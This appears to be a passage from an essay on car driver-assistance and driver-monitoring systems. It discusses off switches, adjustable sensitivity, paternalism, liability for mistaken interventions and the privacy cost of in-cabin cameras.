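If a system can be switched off permanently, a driver who does so after one bad afternoon could lose years of protection. But most drivers in the US check had such a switch and had left the system on. Making the switch slightly harder to reach seems to raise use further. Lane systems with an off setting in a menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button. IIHS's earlier *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* reported that 86% of Volvo XC90s, in which turning off active lane-keeping took several menu steps, had it switched on, well above average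 for the time.

Some drivers may have wanted the system off but never found the menu, so higher use doesn't prove that drivers are happier. Adding a few steps to switch it off can make people think before they give up protection, but if an ordinary driver can't find those steps, they effectively deny the choice.

According to a document from the Austrian Parliament, EU law lets carmakers give drivers a way to switch off emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping through a sequence of actions, but these systems, like the distraction warning, must be on again at the next start. This prevents a driver who switches a system off in a moment of irritation from leaving it off permanently. However, someone who makes two trips a day and always wants the system off must switch it off about 730 times a year. Most of that burden falls on drivers whom the monitor often misjudges, who have the best reason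 to want it off.

Subaru's driver monitor normally comes back on at each start, but the car can save a registered driver's choice to keep it off if the camera recognises that driver's face. Drivers who object to the camera must therefore let it identify them if they want the monitor to stay off from one trip to the next.

Letting drivers adjust the sensitivity keeps some protection for people who might otherwise switch everything off. But less annoying settings also tend to act later. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, quoted in CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows*, says that a car set to intervene sooner is more insurable but more annoying to drive. Drivers who look away most will get the most alerts and have the strongest motive to choose the least sensitive setting. A carmaker could reduce this risk by letting drivers adjust early nudges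 but not last-second braking.

Manufacturers also adjust sensitivity themselves. In 2024, Mitsubishi used a software update to make the driver monitor in its Triton pickup less sensitive. The change may well have improved the monitor, but drivers who have learned when a system acts need to be told that its timing has changed.

Many carmakers in the US have already removed the switch for turning off emergency braking. Ford's F-150 pickup still had one because, as Cox and colleagues explain, an owner may fit equipment such as a snowplough to the front bumper. Even a very good system needs to allow an exception when the driver has information that the system lacks.

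### Protecting drivers from themselves

Carmakers and regulators can more easily justify removing the off switch when a system protects other people. John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult to prevent harm to others, but not only for the adult's own good. On that view, a driver has no more right to disable automatic braking for pedestrians than to disable the brake lights. A driver who is alone on an empty road has a stronger claim to switch off a system that would stop the car drifting into a ditch.

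The threshold rule for intervening can express the difference. Suppose a driver has deliberately opted out of help. Split the expected harm into harm to others and harm to the driver, and give the driver's own harm a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

H = harm to others + w × harm to the driver

The opt-out makes no difference when *w* is 1, and the system counts only effects on other people when *w* is 0. The figures below are invented, and an unwanted nudge again counts as a loss of 1 unit.

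| Drift towards | Harm to driver | Harm to others | Act above, if w = 1 | Act above, if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty verge | 3.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 67% |
| Oncoming lane | 4 | 4 | 11% | 20% |

If a distracted driver has a 50% chance of not responding, the car should help near the oncoming lane even if the driver has opted out. Near the verge, the opt-out can be reason enough for the car not to help, but only if the driver's safety is given less than a seventh of its usual weight. Overruling a deliberate refusal may also do more than 1 unit of harm, which would strengthen the case for respecting the opt-out.

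Few interventions protect only the driver. Passengers, including children, may have had no say in the settings. A car that leaves the road can hit a cyclist, and one that overcorrects can cross into oncoming traffic. The clearest example of protecting drivers only from themselves is probably a warning about a long glance on an empty road, when nothing has yet gone wrong. Braking for a pedestrian or stationary traffic clearly protects other people too. But needless braking can also harm others, which is a reason to avoid it.

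Defenders of compulsory help can reasonably answer the charge of paternalism by saying that a driver who drifts while looking at a phone has not chosen to leave the road, so a push back into the lane carries out the driver's wishes. This justifies having the system on by default and letting it act without asking, but not overruling someone who decided, while attentive, to switch it off. Regulators would point out that such drivers may overestimate their own attention, but they may also have a face or glasses that the camera often misreads.

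German lorry drivers make a similar distinction, since 56% turn off lane-keeping but only 5% turn off emergency braking. UK car owners make this distinction much less, and 34% told Which? that they switch off emergency braking at least sometimes. That choice is the hardest to defend, because emergency braking protects other people as well as the driver.

### Who is responsible when the machine gets it wrong?

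Suppose a driver steers around a cyclist, the monitor mistakes a glance over the shoulder for distraction, and the car steers back into the cyclist. In response to Eileen's complaint, Hyundai told Which? that its systems are aids and that the driver "remains ultimately responsible" for controlling the car. Holding the driver responsible is reasonable if the driver can overpower the system at once and knows how.

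The case for holding drivers responsible is much weaker if they cannot override the system, as in 19 of the collisions in the Delft experiment. Those drivers would be blamed for something they were trying to prevent. Responsibility should depend on control, so a carmaker that gives its system more authority over the wheel should accept more of the blame for what the system does.

Carmakers could reply that if they had to answer for every wrong push but not for crashes they failed to prevent, they would build weaker systems and more distracted drivers would die. That danger is real, but a regulator could reduce it by judging a system on its whole record, including the crashes it prevents, while still requiring an override that works.

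The opposite failure occurs when a driver looks at a phone, expects help and gets none. The driver bears most of the responsibility, because they chose to look away and were still in control. The carmaker shares it if it advertised more than the system could do, or if it knew of a common cause of failure, such as dark glasses, and did not warn drivers.

Hiding a backup system from drivers would make responsibility harder to assign. A driver who didn't know about the system could not complain that expected help never came, but the carmaker could hardly blame the driver for not overriding it.

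### The price of being watched

Investigators need a record of where the driver looked, what the system did and how hard the driver resisted to settle such disputes. Keeping that record worsens a privacy problem, because a car that helps only during the 5% of a trip when the driver is distracted must already watch the driver for the whole trip. Ordinary lane-keeping interferes more with attentive drivers but doesn't require watching their faces. Distraction-triggered assistance therefore gives drivers more control over steering in exchange for some of their privacy.

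Supporters can answer that a camera need not store anything. If the car processes each image on board and deletes it immediately, the driver gives up little more privacy than with a sensor that detects whether the seat is occupied. But drivers cannot check what the software keeps. An insurer could use a record of where drivers look to set prices, and a haulage firm could use one to discipline its drivers. Some people also dislike being watched, even by someone they trust.

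Carmakers could reduce the loss of privacy by estimating attention from steering alone, but then help would often come later. They could also limit what the car records. Investigators of the San Antonio crash learned a great deal from the last 30 seconds of monitoring data. A car could keep a similarly short record around each intervention or crash, store it on board and let the driver read it. This record would be enough to show whether the driver had resisted a mistaken intervention, without keeping a full history of where the driver looked.
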